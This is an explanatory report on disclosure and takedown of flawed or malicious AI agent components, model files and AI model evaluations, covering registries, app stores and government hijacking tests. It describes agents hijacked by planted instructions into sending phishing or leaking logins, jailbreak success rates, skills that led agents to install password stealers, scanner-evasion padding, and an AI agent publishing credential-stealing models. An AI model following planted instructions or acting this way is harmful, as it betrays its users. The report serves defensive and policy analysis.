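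Permission to defer is as important as the deadlines. APNIC's *Rising CVEs in the AI epoch* (2026) summarises a forecast of about 66,000 CVE records for 2026, over 46% more than first expected, partly because AI finds so many bugs. But the number of flaws that attackers exploit, or are fairly likely to exploit, has stayed roughly flat. Each additional warning therefore makes it harder to attend to the few that are urgent.

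Remote MCP servers are an easier case. When the operator fixes a flaw, every user is protected at once, and attackers who read about the flaw afterward can't use it. Users may still need to know about it, because someone could have read their data before the fix.

### The debate over disclosure deadlines

Coordinated disclosure protects users only if the developer produces a fix. Some researchers therefore set a deadline and publish when it passes. The best-known policy belongs to Project Zero, a Google team that looks for flaws in widely used software. The team gives developers 90 days to fix a flaw, or seven if attackers are already exploiting it. If the developer meets the deadline, the team normally gives users another 30 days to update before it publishes the details.

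Supporters argue that developers delay when nobody is watching. Arora, Telang and two colleagues found in 2010 that disclosure made a vendor nearly two and a half times as likely to release a patch at any given moment. PHP's history also supports this argument. Its security team knew of a possible problem in 2024, but no outside researcher was holding the team to a deadline because PHP's own developer had found the first signs. The team couldn't agree on a fix, and the foundation now calls the delay a "structural failure". After Calif reported the problem, the team took 71 days to fix it, which would have met a 90-day deadline.

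Opponents reply that some fixes are hard. Every solution the PHP team considered risked breaking other software or creating new weaknesses. Publishing on day 90 without a fix would have forced website owners to either go offline or wait for an attack. In the model, *a* would have been close to zero.

In July 2025 Project Zero began trying a compromise. Within a week of reporting a flaw, it announces which product has one and when the deadline expires, but gives no technical details. The announcement puts pressure on the developer and tells attackers little if the product has millions of lines of code. This suits agent components less well, because naming a small component gives attackers most of what they need to find the flaw. A skill may be 200 lines long, and an attacker who hears that it contains a serious flaw can ask a language model to find it.

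Small components are usually easier to repair, and most users can do without them for a few days, so a 90-day delay in naming a typical skill is hard to justify. A registry can suspend downloads while the developer writes a fix, then name the skill when the fix is ready. If attackers are already exploiting the flaw, the registry should name the skill immediately, since waiting mainly keeps the victims uninformed.

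Malicious components need no grace period, because their publishers have nothing to fix. Asking a publisher for an explanation is still fair and can prevent a mistake, but the registry should block the component first.

### Which details to publish

Users and attackers need different parts of a finding, so a warning can often serve users without giving attackers much help.

| Part of the finding | Value to users | Value to attackers | When to publish |
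|---|---|---|---|
| Name, publisher and version | High. They can check whether they have it | Low if malicious, but high for a small vulnerable component | Immediately if malicious or under attack, otherwise with the fix |
| Effect, such as "copies email to an outside address" | High. They learn how urgent it is and what to replace | Low if malicious. It narrows the search for a flaw | With the name |
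| Indicators of compromise, such as file hashes and domains | High for past users, who can look for damage | Moderate. The attacker learns which servers and files to replace | With the name, except for addresses that expose stolen data |
| Exact cause, or the full text of malicious instructions | Low for most users, but useful to developers of similar components | High. It shortens the work of building or copying an attack | After most users have acted |
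| Working exploit | Very low for most users. Security teams can test their defences with it | Very high | Privately at first, and publicly only if there is a good reason |

How much naming a component helps attackers will change as AI models improve. If a model can turn a one-sentence description into a working attack, withholding the exploit delays attackers less than it used to, and users need the fix sooner.

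Withholding details also hurts defenders. The PHP Foundation says that a video Calif published by mistake sped up the development of exploits, but CrowdSec also used the leaked information to get a protective rule running 3 hours and 47 minutes before PHP released its fix. Researchers can get much of this benefit without a leak by giving the details privately to registries and security companies before publishing. The recipients should then protect everyone they can, but Wordfence gave only its paying customers a rule against the WordPress attack on the day of disclosure and scheduled it for users of its free version 30 days later.

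A warning without an exploit is also harder to check, and checking is necessary because reports can be fabricated, as the SQLite ones were. The researcher can send the working attack to the registry and to one independent reviewer, who publicly confirm that it works. The researcher can also publish a hash of the withheld file with the accusation. Attackers can't use the hash, but once the file is released, anyone can use it to verify that the researcher had that evidence on the day of the accusation.

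## Takedowns in app stores and agent registries

Researchers who warn about a component have to choose which details to publish, but a registry can remove it and publish nothing. A silent takedown protects only people who haven't installed the component yet. It also hurts honest publishers, who can't correct a fault or answer an accusation without knowing what it is.

The effect of a silent takedown depends partly on how long the component has been available. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a password-stealing skill has 2,000 users and gains 50 more every day. Removing it spares 1,500 people over the next 30 days. If the registry also warned the existing users and 60% of them acted in time, it would protect another 1,200. For a skill that appeared yesterday and has 50 users, the same warning would protect only 30.

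Silence also leaves outsiders to guess why a component disappeared. Figures from app stores show how easily they could guess wrong.

### What Apple and Google disclose

Apple's *2025 App Store Transparency Report* lists 166,899 apps removed during the year, from a store of about 2.2 million. Nearly 98% were removed for fraud (90,608) or under a design rule (72,271). Apple attributes the design removals to its continuing clean-up of outdated apps. Someone who notices that an app is gone therefore can't tell whether Apple removed it for fraud or because it was outdated.

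Other takedowns reflect politics more than safety. In 2025 Apple removed 2,045 apps at governments' demand. Russia accounted for 1,213 of them, up from 171 in 2024 and seven in 2022, according to Meduza's *Apple removed 1,213 apps at Russia's internet regulator's request in 2025* (2026). All 39 apps removed in the United States were from ByteDance, the Chinese company behind TikTok. A law on apps controlled by foreign adversaries required Apple to remove them, and Apple restored them in February 2025. Apple removes apps only in the country that demands it, so they may still be available elsewhere.

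Developers can appeal. The 2024 figures here come from AppleInsider.

| | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Apps removed | 82,509 | 166,899 |
| Appeals against removals | 26,224 | 26,305 |
| Apps restored after an appeal | 421 | 423 |
| Developer accounts terminated | 146,747 | 193,035 |
| Developer accounts restored after an appeal | 225 | 499 |

Apple removed twice as many apps in 2025 as in 2024, but the numbers of appeals and restorations hardly changed. In both years about 1.6% of appeals succeeded. Apple says this is because most developers who appeal had lost their apps over fraud or illegality. That is plausible, and a developer who abandoned an app years ago has little reason to appeal. But Apple is judging its own decisions, and its report doesn't name the removed apps, so outsiders can't check a sample.

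Google seems to reverse terminations much more often than Apple. The VPN company Surfshark (2026) compared the two stores' transparency data and found that Google terminated about 126,000 developer accounts in 2025 and restored more than 12,500, eight times as many as it restored the year before. That is roughly one restoration for every ten terminations, compared with one for every 387 at Apple. Google may have made more mistakes or been more willing to correct them. Some of the restored accounts may have been terminated in earlier years.

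The companies also differ in what they do for people who already have a dangerous app. When Apple removes an app from its store, the app usually stays on phones that already have it. Google's Play Protect, which checks the apps on Android phones, can warn the owner about a harmful app or disable it.

### How Microsoft removed and restored Material Theme

In 2025, Microsoft remotely uninstalled Material Theme, a colour theme for its code editor, Visual Studio Code. The extension had nearly four million installations. Two researchers, Amit Assaraf and Itay Kruk, had reported that it contained malicious code. Microsoft also banned the developer, Mattia Astorino, whose extensions had more than 13 million installations altogether, according to SC Media's *Microsoft restores VS Code theme flagged as malicious*.

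The dates below come from *VS Code Material Theme is Not a Malware* (2025), on Huli's blog, and are in Taiwan time.

| Date in 2025 | Event |
|---|---|
| February 26 | Users see a message that their editor has uninstalled an extension "reported to be problematic". A member of Microsoft's team writes on the discussion site Hacker News that the company's researchers have confirmed signs of malicious intent |
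| February 27 | Microsoft starts a public list of removed packages and gives its reasons. Koi publishes an article saying that the theme contains malware |
| February 28 | Astorino denies the accusation and asks Microsoft to restore his account |
| March 7 | Microsoft deletes the entry from its list |
| March 12 | Microsoft apologises and announces that it has restored the extensions |

Nobody produced evidence that the theme had contacted a malicious server or stolen anything, though it did look suspicious. It contained JavaScript code, which a colour theme doesn't normally need, and somebody had deliberately made that code hard to read. Astorino had been planning a paid version and may have wanted to hide how it worked. The code also mentioned usernames and passwords, but these references probably belonged to ordinary code for splitting web addresses into their parts. A user who unscrambled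 the code reported that its utility for starting other programs was a leftover build script.

Astorino blamed an outdated third-party package, which he said he could have replaced "in 30 seconds". He also wrote that Microsoft had never contacted him, before or after the ban. Microsoft might have settled the matter in a day by asking him about the unreadable code, and it could have suspended the theme while it waited for his answer.

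Microsoft had good reasons to act quickly, since a real backdoor in four million programmers' editors could have been a disaster, and losing a colour theme does a user almost no harm. The blogger Huli would probably have removed the theme too, but argues that Microsoft should have stressed that its investigation was unfinished. Microsoft's entry in the list of removed packages cited "heavily obfuscated code and unreasonable dependencies", which described the code with some judgement mixed in. Its comment on Hacker News went further and spoke of malicious intent, which Microsoft had to retract.

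In an unusually frank apology, Scott Hanselman, a Microsoft vice president, wrote that "we moved fast and we messed up" and promised a clearer policy on obfuscated code and better scanners. But Microsoft deleted the list entry five days before it explained why, so anyone who checked the list in between found neither the accusation nor a retraction. Assaraf still maintained that the theme had contained malicious code, though he no longer attributed malice to Astorino and thought Microsoft had moved too fast. Koi added a note that Microsoft had restored the publisher, but left the original accusation above it.

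### What the EU's Digital Services Act requires

The European Union's Digital Services Act (DSA) addresses the kind of treatment Astorino described. Article 17 requires online services to give reasons when they restrict what somebody has posted, and Article 20 requires many of them to hear complaints.

| | Article 17: reasons | Article 20: complaints |
|---|---|---|
| Who has the duty | Hosting services of any size, meaning services that store information for their users | Online platforms, meaning hosting services that also distribute the information to the public, unless they are small companies |
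| What triggers it | The service removes, hides or demotes content, or suspends an account or payments, because it considers the content illegal or against its terms | The platform makes a decision of this kind, or rejects somebody's request to remove content |
| What the service must do | Explain what it did, the facts and the rule it relied on, and how to challenge the decision | Accept complaints electronically and free of charge for at least six months, and reverse the decision if a complaint gives sufficient grounds |
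| Rule on automation | Tell the user if automated tools played a part | Have qualified staff supervise decisions on complaints, so that software doesn't decide alone |

The service must give its reasons no later than the moment the restriction begins. A registry can still block a dangerous skill immediately if it sends the explanation at the same time. The service doesn't have to give reasons if it has no contact details for the user, if a public authority ordered the removal under the DSA's procedure, or if the content is deceptive commercial material in large volumes. The last exception might cover an account that uploads hundreds of malicious skills, but it wouldn't cover a developer with one doubtful extension.

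The law applies to services offered to people in the EU, wherever the company is based, so it covers GitHub and the Apple, Google and Microsoft app stores. A company with fewer than 50 staff and annual turnover or assets of no more than €10 million is normally exempt from Article 20 but must still follow Article 17.

The DSA applies less clearly to agent registries. It covers services "normally" provided for payment. A free service can qualify if it earns money another way, such as through advertising, but a non-commercial catalogue run by volunteers may not. The registry skills.sh raises a different problem because it lists skills stored on GitHub. GitHub clearly owes a publisher reasons for deleting a repository. The registry might owe separate reasons for dropping the listing, but that may depend on whether the publisher supplied the listing or the registry compiled it.

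An older EU law on relations between platforms and businesses also requires a complaints system. Apple's *App Store annual report on P2B internal complaint-handling system* counts 48 complaints about suspended apps and terminated accounts in the year to July 12, 2025, which took just under four days on average to process. These figures suggest that a large store can handle formal complaints quickly. The number of complaints is small probably because most developers use Apple's ordinary appeals process.

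Neither Article 17 nor Article 20 requires a service to warn people who have already installed a component. Article 32 comes closest. It requires an online marketplace that learns it has offered an illegal product to inform consumers who bought it in the previous six months. This duty probably doesn't help people who install a free skill, because they haven't bought anything. Online platforms, except those run by small companies, must also send their statements of reasons to a public European Commission database. The statements leave out personal data, which protects accused publishers but makes it hard to look up a particular skill.

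### What the official MCP Registry removes

The official MCP Registry opened in September 2025 as a central catalogue of public MCP servers. It stores descriptions of the servers but not their code, and other catalogues and agent programs copy these descriptions. When it announced the launch, the project behind the registry said that users could flag servers that contain malware or impersonate other services, and that maintainers could then remove them from public view (Model Context Protocol, 2025).

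Model Context Protocol's *The MCP Registry Moderation Policy* describes the registry's rules as permissive. The rules were the same in July 2026, when the registry was still in preview.

| Maintainers remove | Maintainers don't remove |
|---|---|
| Illegal content, including copyright violations and hacking tools | Servers with security vulnerabilities |
| Malware, regardless of its author's intentions | Low-quality or buggy servers |
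| Spam, such as one server submitted under several names | Servers that do the same thing as others |
| Servers that don't work | Servers with adult content |

The maintainers disregard intent, which is the hardest thing to establish about malware. The registry's terms of service also forbid malware shared "in good faith or for research purposes", which would rule out the "canary" package mcp-server-postgres. But the policy is stricter on hacking tools than OpenSSF's malware database is, and a maintainer who read it literally could remove a legitimate program for testing a network's defences.

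Leaving vulnerable servers in the registry is reasonable, since a takedown would punish a developer for a mistake that an update could fix. But the registry's policy doesn't provide for warning labels, so someone who finds a server there has to look elsewhere, such as in CVE records, to learn that it has a dangerous flaw.

The Model Context Protocol project tells users of its registry to assume "minimal-to-no moderation". It expects most moderation to come from the package hosts that store the code, such as npm and PyPI, and from the catalogues that copy the registry's data. It asks people who find a malicious server to report it to the package host first and then open an issue on the registry's GitHub page.

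The maintainers explained this division of labour in *Data replication model, and fast takedown of nasty servers*, a discussion on GitHub. Because the registry doesn't host source code, they thought the hosts were responsible for deleting malicious code. They called this view "perhaps naive / insufficient" and said the project had no long-term staff to run a central system. They were open to letting community members report problems or to getting help from a company.

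The package host npm often replaces a malicious package with an empty placeholder, which keeps anyone else from taking the name and shows later visitors that the original was removed. PyPI, another package host, can quarantine a project so nobody can install it while administrators investigate. But remote MCP servers have no package host. The registry can delete a malicious remote server's listing, but agents already connected to the server can keep sending it data.

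There is also little sign that downstream catalogues vet the servers they list. The security company OX found no marketplace vetting across 15,465 indexed MCP servers, according to The Hacker News' *Welcome to the Jungle* (2026). Some servers pointed to expired domains, which a stranger could register. Others ran through consumer tunnels, services that make a program on a personal computer reachable from the internet.

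### Why "deleted" is an incomplete removal record

When maintainers remove a server, they set its status to "deleted" but normally leave its description available to software that queries the registry. They erase the description only in extreme cases, such as when the text itself is illegal. Keeping the entry is better than letting it disappear, because a catalogue that has already copied it can find out that its status has changed.

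However, the status alone doesn't show why a server was deleted. Publishers can also mark their own servers as deleted, perhaps because they have renamed a product or stopped supporting it, and can attach a message. A program that reads only the status can't distinguish an email server that its developer retired from one that maintainers removed for stealing email. Adding a reason code and a date would solve this.

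A removal also takes time to spread. Other catalogues are expected to copy Model Context Protocol's data regularly but infrequently, for example once an hour. A catalogue that updates hourly could show a removed server for up to an hour, and an agent program that updates its own copy once a day could show it for another day. In the GitHub discussion, a member of the team behind Microsoft's extension marketplace raised this concern and asked for a public log of deletions, so catalogues could track removals without downloading the whole list each time. A maintainer replied that nobody had designed one but it would be a reasonable addition.

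### How ClawHub and skills.sh compare

ClawHub relies much more on automation. Since February 2026 it has approved skills that its automated review classifies as benign, put warnings on suspicious ones and blocked downloads of malicious ones. Publishers can appeal by email, which matters a great deal because scanners often disagree. In June 2026 ClawHub announced that it would also use an NVIDIA screening tool that describes what each skill does.

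The registry skills.sh doesn't appear to have published removal rules comparable to the MCP Registry's, but its owner, Vercel, does remove listings, such as the fake Paperclip skills.

| | VS Code marketplace | Official MCP Registry | ClawHub | skills.sh |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who decides | Microsoft | Maintainers, often after a user's report | Automated review, with staff acting on outside reports | Vercel |
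| Evidence shown to the public | A short reason, in the Material Theme case | None required by the policy | Scanner results on the skill's audit page | Pass or fail results from outside scanners |
| Notice to the publisher | None, according to Astorino | None promised in the policy | A verdict on the listing | Unclear |
| Appeal | Astorino used a public GitHub issue | A public GitHub issue | Email | Unclear |
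| Removal record | A public list of removed packages | A "deleted" status, usually with the old description | Inconsistent: some early malicious skills are gone and others still have a listing marked malicious | Unclear |
| Warning to existing users | Automatic uninstallation and a brief message | None promised in the policy | A label, if they look at the listing again | Unclear |

Public and private appeals each have drawbacks. To appeal to the MCP Registry, a publisher has to repeat the accusation on GitHub, where customers and search engines will find it. But a public appeal also lets anyone examine the evidence and offer support, as programmers did for Astorino. An email to ClawHub attracts less attention, but users looking at a blocked skill can't tell that its publisher has objected or how long the registry has taken to reply. Registries could offer a private appeal and publish only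 its date and outcome.

Microsoft was the only one of the four operators to reach existing users directly, which it could do because it controls both the marketplace and the editor. The OpenClaw project is in a similar position because it makes an agent and runs ClawHub. The MCP Registry can publish a removal, but only the many companies that make the programs that connect to MCP servers can show affected users a message.

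Forced uninstallation is a risky power for agent registries to copy. A mistake reaches every user within hours, and deleting a skill may destroy evidence that its owner needs to work out what an attacker took. Disabling the skill and explaining why would usually protect people just as well and would be easier to undo.

### Five malicious skills that ClawHub had not blocked

Between February and May 2026, after ClawHub had started scanning with VirusTotal, Unit 42 found five malicious skills that people could still download.

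| Skill | What it did |
|---|---|
| ai-tradingview-assistant-for-macos and tradingview-ai-indicator-assistant | Sent the agent to a web page with a command that installed a password stealer on Macs |
| omnicogg | Installed Atomic Stealer, using a file with 22 megabytes of filler to get past scanners |
| money-radar | Recommended financial products through links that earned its publisher a commission |
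| letssendit | Had agents pool cryptocurrency in the operator's wallet to drive up the price of a token |

The TradingView skills used the same false "prerequisite" as more than 300 skills in the ClawHavoc campaign, but with a new server and a different password stealer, so blocking the servers from the earlier reports would not have stopped them. The omnicogg case is more troubling because JFrog had publicly disclosed that skill in March and ClawHub still offered it in mid-May. The Snyk team had noted the same gap between warning and takedown in February. To close it, the registry needs someone whose job is to act on published reports.

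The last two skills would be harder to classify under the MCP Registry's policy because neither needed to install a malicious program. Letssendit was a financial scheme, which might count as illegal content. Money-radar gave financial advice that its publisher could change at any time by editing a file on an outside website. Commission links are common and legal in many places, so whether money-radar was malicious depends largely on what its publisher told users about them.

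After Unit 42 reported the five skills, OpenClaw deleted them and banned the accounts. This stopped new downloads from ClawHub. But money-radar fetched its recommendations directly from the publisher's website, so deleting the listing would not by itself disable an installed copy. A takedown also does not return cryptocurrency that agents have already sent.

Some earlier malicious skills scheduled a task on the user's computer that kept contacting the attackers after the skill was gone. Telling these users only that the skill has been removed would be dangerously reassuring, because they also need to find and delete the scheduled task. One of the attackers' original servers was still supplying malware to new skills more than three months after researchers first exposed it.

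Unit 42 published the skills' names, the file hashes and the attackers' web addresses, but hid the publishers' account names. Past users can still check whether they have one of the files, but they can't easily tell whether another skill they installed came from the same account. That information would have been useful for the accounts that published password stealers.

### 487 repositories still carrying a removed kit

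On November 26, 2026, the security company AIR reported on TrojanPony, the campaign behind the fake Claude Code skills that steal passwords on Windows. The GitHub account that first published the skills no longer existed, but AIR counted 487 public repositories that still contained the attackers' files. IT之家's *速查：专盯AI Skills的新型攻击肆虐网络，超480个开源仓库沦陷* (2026), a Chinese news report on the findings, breaks down the total.

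| Type of repository | Number |
|---|---|
| Forks, or copies, of the malicious skills | 413 |
| Repositories connected with a fake PC version of the game Grand Theft Auto VI | 51 |
| Legitimate repositories that the attackers had hijacked | 20 |
| Fraudulent AI desktop apps | 3 |

Forks made up 85% of the total. GitHub lets anyone copy a public repository into their own account, and these forks normally survive when the owner of the original deletes it or loses their account, so a host that wants to remove malware has to search for the files as well as the account. Searching by hash finds identical files, but the attackers padded the malicious file in their November versions, which changes its hash.

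The number 487 measures how widely the files had spread on GitHub, not how many victims there were, and some of the copies may never have reached anyone. Bots had created 50 of the fake game's copies, according to ThreatRoundup's *Fake 'Improved' Claude Skills Are Planting a Windows Trojan* (2026), and AIR suspected that the attackers had also inflated some repositories' popularity ratings.

The 20 hijacked repositories all belonged to one real developer, whose access token the attackers had stolen. One repository had 3,300 stars, GitHub's equivalent of likes. Deleting all 487 repositories would have destroyed this developer's work, and a list of "487 malicious publishers" would have accused a victim. For these 20, the host should remove the attackers' changes, help the developer secure the account and tell users which dates were affected. Owners of the 413 forks also deserve a message before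 anyone names them, since some may have copied the skill in good faith and infected their own computers.

Three days after AIR's report, skills.sh still listed the fake skill that Zahn had found, a copy of the popular skill ponytail, with its installation command and three passing scan results. The command may no longer have worked, because the listing pointed to the deleted account. Even so, the page gave anyone who had installed the skill a reason to think it was safe. Replacing the three passes with a removal notice would have taken very little work. According to IT之家, nobody had submitted the malicious files to VirusTotal, so a check against its records of known malware would have found nothing.

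Catalogues copy from one another as well. Island's *AgentBaiting* (July 2026) described an operation with about 7,600 malicious GitHub repositories. More than 800 of them posed as skills or MCP servers, which appeared over 600 times in public AI registries and catalogues. GitHub can break many of these listings at once by deleting the repositories, but each catalogue has to correct its own pages, and a victim may have found the skill through any of them.

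Even if every catalogue removed a component, some agents would still try to install it. Zorz (2026), in *AI coding agents are installing MCP servers that will never be patched*, reports that coding agents choose abandoned MCP servers, some with serious flaws that nobody will fix, because the names appear in their training data. An agent that chooses a server this way never opens the registry page where a warning would appear. To block these installations, the installer would have to check each component's name against a list of removals, which it cannot do if the registry deletes components without keeping such a list.

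## Public negative findings about AI models

An installer could check a skill's name against a list of removed components, but that kind of list can't cover everything people mean by an unsafe AI model. The model's file may contain code that runs when someone loads it. Or the file may be harmless but the model may behave badly, for example by helping with a cyberattack or obeying instructions that a stranger hid in an email.

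Findings about a model's behaviour are a matter of degree, unlike findings about a file, which resemble malware reports because somebody can open the file, find the code and work out what it does. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a US government testing centre within NIST, describes a contest in *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition*. More than 400 people made over 250,000 attempts to hijack agents built on 13 leading models. They succeeded at least once against every model, but far more often against some than others. Because all 13 can be hijacked, only the success rates help a user choose between them.

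### How Hugging Face labels model files

Hugging Face is the main public registry for AI models. Many publishers save their models as pickle files, a common Python format. A pickle file is a list of instructions that Python follows to rebuild the saved data, as Hugging Face's *Pickle Scanning* explains. Those instructions can also call functions, including one that runs any Python code the file contains. Loading a model may therefore also start a password stealer.

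Hugging Face runs antivirus software on every file at each upload. It also lists the functions that a pickle file imports, without running it, and highlights suspicious ones. It warns users that this is "not 100% foolproof". If the publisher deletes a flagged file, the repository appears safe again, according to Hugging Face's *Malware Scanning*. As with a silent takedown, people who downloaded the file earlier get no warning.

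In March 2025, JFrog (2025) analysed all the Hugging Face models that pickle scanning had marked "unsafe" and reported that more than 96% were false positives. One common cause was getattr, a Python function that looks up part of a program by name. Attackers can use it to reach a dangerous command, but many ordinary models use it too. Another 28,000 models, including one with three million downloads a month, had the milder label "suspicious".

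The explanation is convincing, but JFrog was launching a rival scanner on Hugging Face at the time, and it decided for itself which models were harmless. It also saw "clear malicious intent" in a model that only opened the Windows calculator, as researchers routinely do to prove that their code can run. Under a narrower definition of malice, even more of the flags would have been false.

JFrog made a different claim in its press release, that its scanner eliminates more than 96% of the false positives from other scanners (JFrog). Suppose other scanners flag 1,000 models, of which 960 are harmless. If JFrog's scanner cleared 96% of the harmless models and still flagged all 40 dangerous ones, it would also flag about 38 harmless models, so nearly half of its warnings would be wrong.

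*On the (In)Security of Loading Machine Learning Models* (2025), a paper by independent researchers, reports that JFrog's scanner marked harmless models as "Unsafe" because they contained a Lambda layer, a feature for adding custom Python code. JFrog had earlier criticised others for the same mistake. The researchers also uploaded two attacks in a format that none of the scanners supported, and Hugging Face labelled both "Safe" when "Not scanned" would have been accurate.

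Whether Hugging Face flags too many files or too few depends on whether a flag is meant to mark risky files or only malicious ones. *A Large-Scale Exploit Instrumentation Study of AI/ML Supply Chain Attacks* (2024) examined 13,466 files in formats that can run code and found that Hugging Face's scanner had flagged only 38% of them. The other 8,329 were risky, because an attacker could insert code into them, but not necessarily malicious.

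### What has changed since JFrog's count

Hugging Face now shows JFrog's results next to those of other scanners. In October 2025 it added verdicts from VirusTotal, with a link to the full public report (VirusTotal (2025)), and Cisco has agreed to supply an updated antivirus engine for every public file. The 96% figure therefore applies to the labels of March 2025, and nobody seems to have repeated the count for the new ones. The scanners still disagree, and JFrog's *Detecting Malicious AI Models* cautions that some models marked "Dangerous" on Hugging Face are not malicious and some malicious ones are not marked.

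It is less clear how a publisher can get a wrong label removed. In a forum thread, *Unsafe classification and false-positive*, a publisher asked where to report a mistaken warning on a model that rates the severity of software flaws. The only reply came from someone who didn't know the procedure and suggested the email address in Hugging Face's documentation.

Real attacks continue, though they are rare. *GGUF LLM Models with Hidden Malware on Hugging Face Reached 2400+ Victims* (Düzgün, 2026) reports a scan of all 3,273,389 public model repositories that found five malicious models. The "victims" in the title are 2,428 downloads, and nobody knows how many of those led to an infection. Five is probably a minimum, because the investigation concentrated on one file format. Even so, a scanner that wrongly flagged one harmless repository in 10,000 would raise about 327 false alarms across the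 registry.

The main attack in that scan doesn't fit neatly into either category. The attacker hid malware at the end of the model file. They later changed the chat template, the text a program wraps around each prompt, so that the model would print a command to unpack the malware. The harm reaches the user through the model's answer, but the evidence is in the file, so a warning can still cite the file's hash.

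Warnings can also miss an attack. In November 2026, JFrog found an AI agent publishing fake models that stole passwords and keys. One had no model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) and drew no warning, according to ThreatRoundup's *An AI Agent Built Hugging Face Malware, Then Leaked Its Own Keys* (2026). Hugging Face disabled all 13 repositories the same day.

### The US government's evaluation of DeepSeek

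On September 30, 2025, CAISI published an evaluation of R1, R1-0528 and V3.1, three models from the Chinese company DeepSeek. It compared them with OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss, and with Anthropic's Opus 4.

To test for hijacking, CAISI gave agents malicious instructions designed to divert them from their users' tasks. Agents built on R1-0528, the most secure of the three DeepSeek models, were on average 12 times more likely to follow these instructions than agents built on the US frontier models. In a simulated environment, hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and gave away login details. CAISI also tested jailbreaking, which means wording a request so that a model gives help it would normally refuse. With a common jailbreak, R1-0528 responded to 94% of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the US models.

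The jailbreak result is easier to interpret because it includes both rates. For hijacking, the announcement gives only the ratio, which could mean 60% against 5% or 1.2% against 0.1%. A company deciding whether to let an agent read its email would treat those two cases very differently.

CAISI has since evaluated four more Chinese models, the last of them with the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI).

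| Published | Model | Main comparison models | Hijacking and safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | Kimi K2 Thinking | GPT-5, Opus 4, gpt-oss and earlier DeepSeek models | No figures |
| May 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | GPT-5.5, GPT-5.4 mini, Opus 4.6 | No figures in this evaluation |
| July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | GPT-5.5, three versions of Opus, and other Chinese models | No public attack hijacked it, but its safeguards were mixed |
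| July 2026 | Kimi K3 | GLM-5.2 and unnamed US models | Its safeguards did not prevent attempts to build exploits |

The claim that DeepSeek is 12 times easier to hijack is about a 2025 model. CAISI (2026) measured only the abilities and cost of DeepSeek V4 Pro in its May evaluation, but it included DeepSeek V4 in the hijacking tests for its July report on GLM-5.2.

CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) shows why a single word like "unsafe" is a poor summary. None of 31 public hijacking attacks worked on GLM-5.2. An automated system then created new attacks tailored to each model tested. GLM-5.2 withstood more of these than the other open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, but fewer than the closed US models. It refused most of 30 malicious requests about hacking, even with a jailbreak, but it never refused any of ten tasks that involved building a working exploit without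 an openly malicious purpose.

### Was CAISI a fair judge?

An obvious criticism is that a government was judging a rival country's products. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, whose department includes CAISI, presented the DeepSeek results as an evaluation of "American vs. adversary AI" and called reliance on foreign AI "dangerous and shortsighted". The announcement listed DeepSeek's cost and its repetition of Chinese government narratives alongside its security problems, which made the safety warning harder to separate from promotion of American AI. In November 2026, a report from the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) similarly combined findings about the risks of Chinese models with a recommendation to "Build the American Alternative".

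CAISI's later work gives some reason to trust its measurements. It reported GLM-5.2's resistance to hijacking, and it found V4 Pro cheaper to use than a comparable US model on five of seven benchmarks. For V4 Pro, it also committed to the benchmarks in advance, so it couldn't choose the ones that made the model look worst. But fair measurements don't remove bias in the choice of what to evaluate. All five of these evaluations targeted Chinese models, as the president's AI Action Plan had directed, and included US models only for comparison.

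The test conditions also favoured the closed US models on security. For the GLM-5.2 tests, CAISI used OpenAI's and Anthropic's models through their online services, with the companies' extra filters switched on. It downloaded the Chinese models and ran them on its own servers without adding any filters. This is a fair comparison for a company that plans to run GLM-5.2 itself without added filters. It is less informative for people who use the model through Z.ai's service, where CAISI acknowledges that results might differ.

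To measure each model's maximum ability to carry out attacks, UK AISI and CAISI switched off the US models' filters when comparing them with Kimi K3. The US models built exploits that could take over a program in 20 of 41 tasks on average, while Kimi K3 built none (UK AISI and CAISI, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities*, 2026). News coverage described Kimi K3 as far behind (e.g. Shen, *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*, 2026). For someone worried about misuse, a low score on this test is good news. Outsiders can't repeat the comparison because the evaluators didn't name the US models.

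### A proposal for reporting flaws in AI models

Governments see only some of the problems, and outside researchers who find others often have nowhere suitable to report them. In *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (2025), Shayne Longpre and co-authors proposed three changes, modelled partly on software security:

- Researchers would submit standard flaw reports that identify the system and version, describe how to reproduce the problem, and explain which policy it violates.
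- Developers would run disclosure programmes that cover more than security bugs, and would promise not to sue or ban people who test in good faith and follow agreed rules.
- A shared system would pass each report to every developer whose models might have the same flaw.

The hijacking competition supports the case for sharing. Some attacks worked across many models, and attacks that succeeded against the more robust models were particularly likely to work on weaker ones. A researcher who tells only one developer may therefore leave the users of more vulnerable models exposed. But sharing a working attack widely increases the risk of a leak.

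Parts of this system exist, although not all of them stem from the proposal. AVID, a public database of AI flaws, publishes reports on named models. One report (AVID (2026)) covers a test designed to make Kimi-K2-Instruct-0905 produce a hostile phrase. It names the model's developer, Moonshot AI, and the company that hosted the model for the test, Together AI. Naming the host is useful because another host might add filters. The table lists 98 of 256 attempts as "passed", a score of 38.3, but the text above it refers to counting failures, so a reader could easily mistake 38.3% for the failure rate. The table implies a failure rate of 61.7%.

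The *Frontier Hazard Tracker* from Gray Swan, the company that ran the hijacking competition, goes further in comparing models. Gray Swan had published reports on 78 models by December 2026. The tracker puts the chance that a single jailbreak attempt will get help with chemical weapons at 5.7% for Google's Gemini 4 Neon and 1.4% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra. If attempts were independent, at least one of 20 attempts would succeed 69% of the time against Gemini 4 Neon and 25% of the time against Astra. Gray Swan keeps its test questions private so that developers can't train on them, but this also prevents outsiders from checking the scores.

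Neither project provides the legal protection that Longpre and co-authors wanted or guarantees that a report reaches every affected developer. That protection still seems to depend on what each developer promises. A researcher can publish a bad score, but may have to send the details to each company separately and risk losing access to its models.

### Can a behavioural finding be fixed or withdrawn?

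A developer can usually fix a software flaw by correcting the code, and can often test whether the flaw is gone. Hijacking has no comparable fix, because a model trained to resist known attacks may still fall to new ones. Developers can usually show only a lower rate of successful hijacking on a particular test.

The developer of a closed model can at least update it or add a filter for everyone at once. But UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* points out that a developer who releases open weights permanently loses the ability to withdraw the model or control who uses it. The developer can release a safer version, but this doesn't replace the copies people already have.

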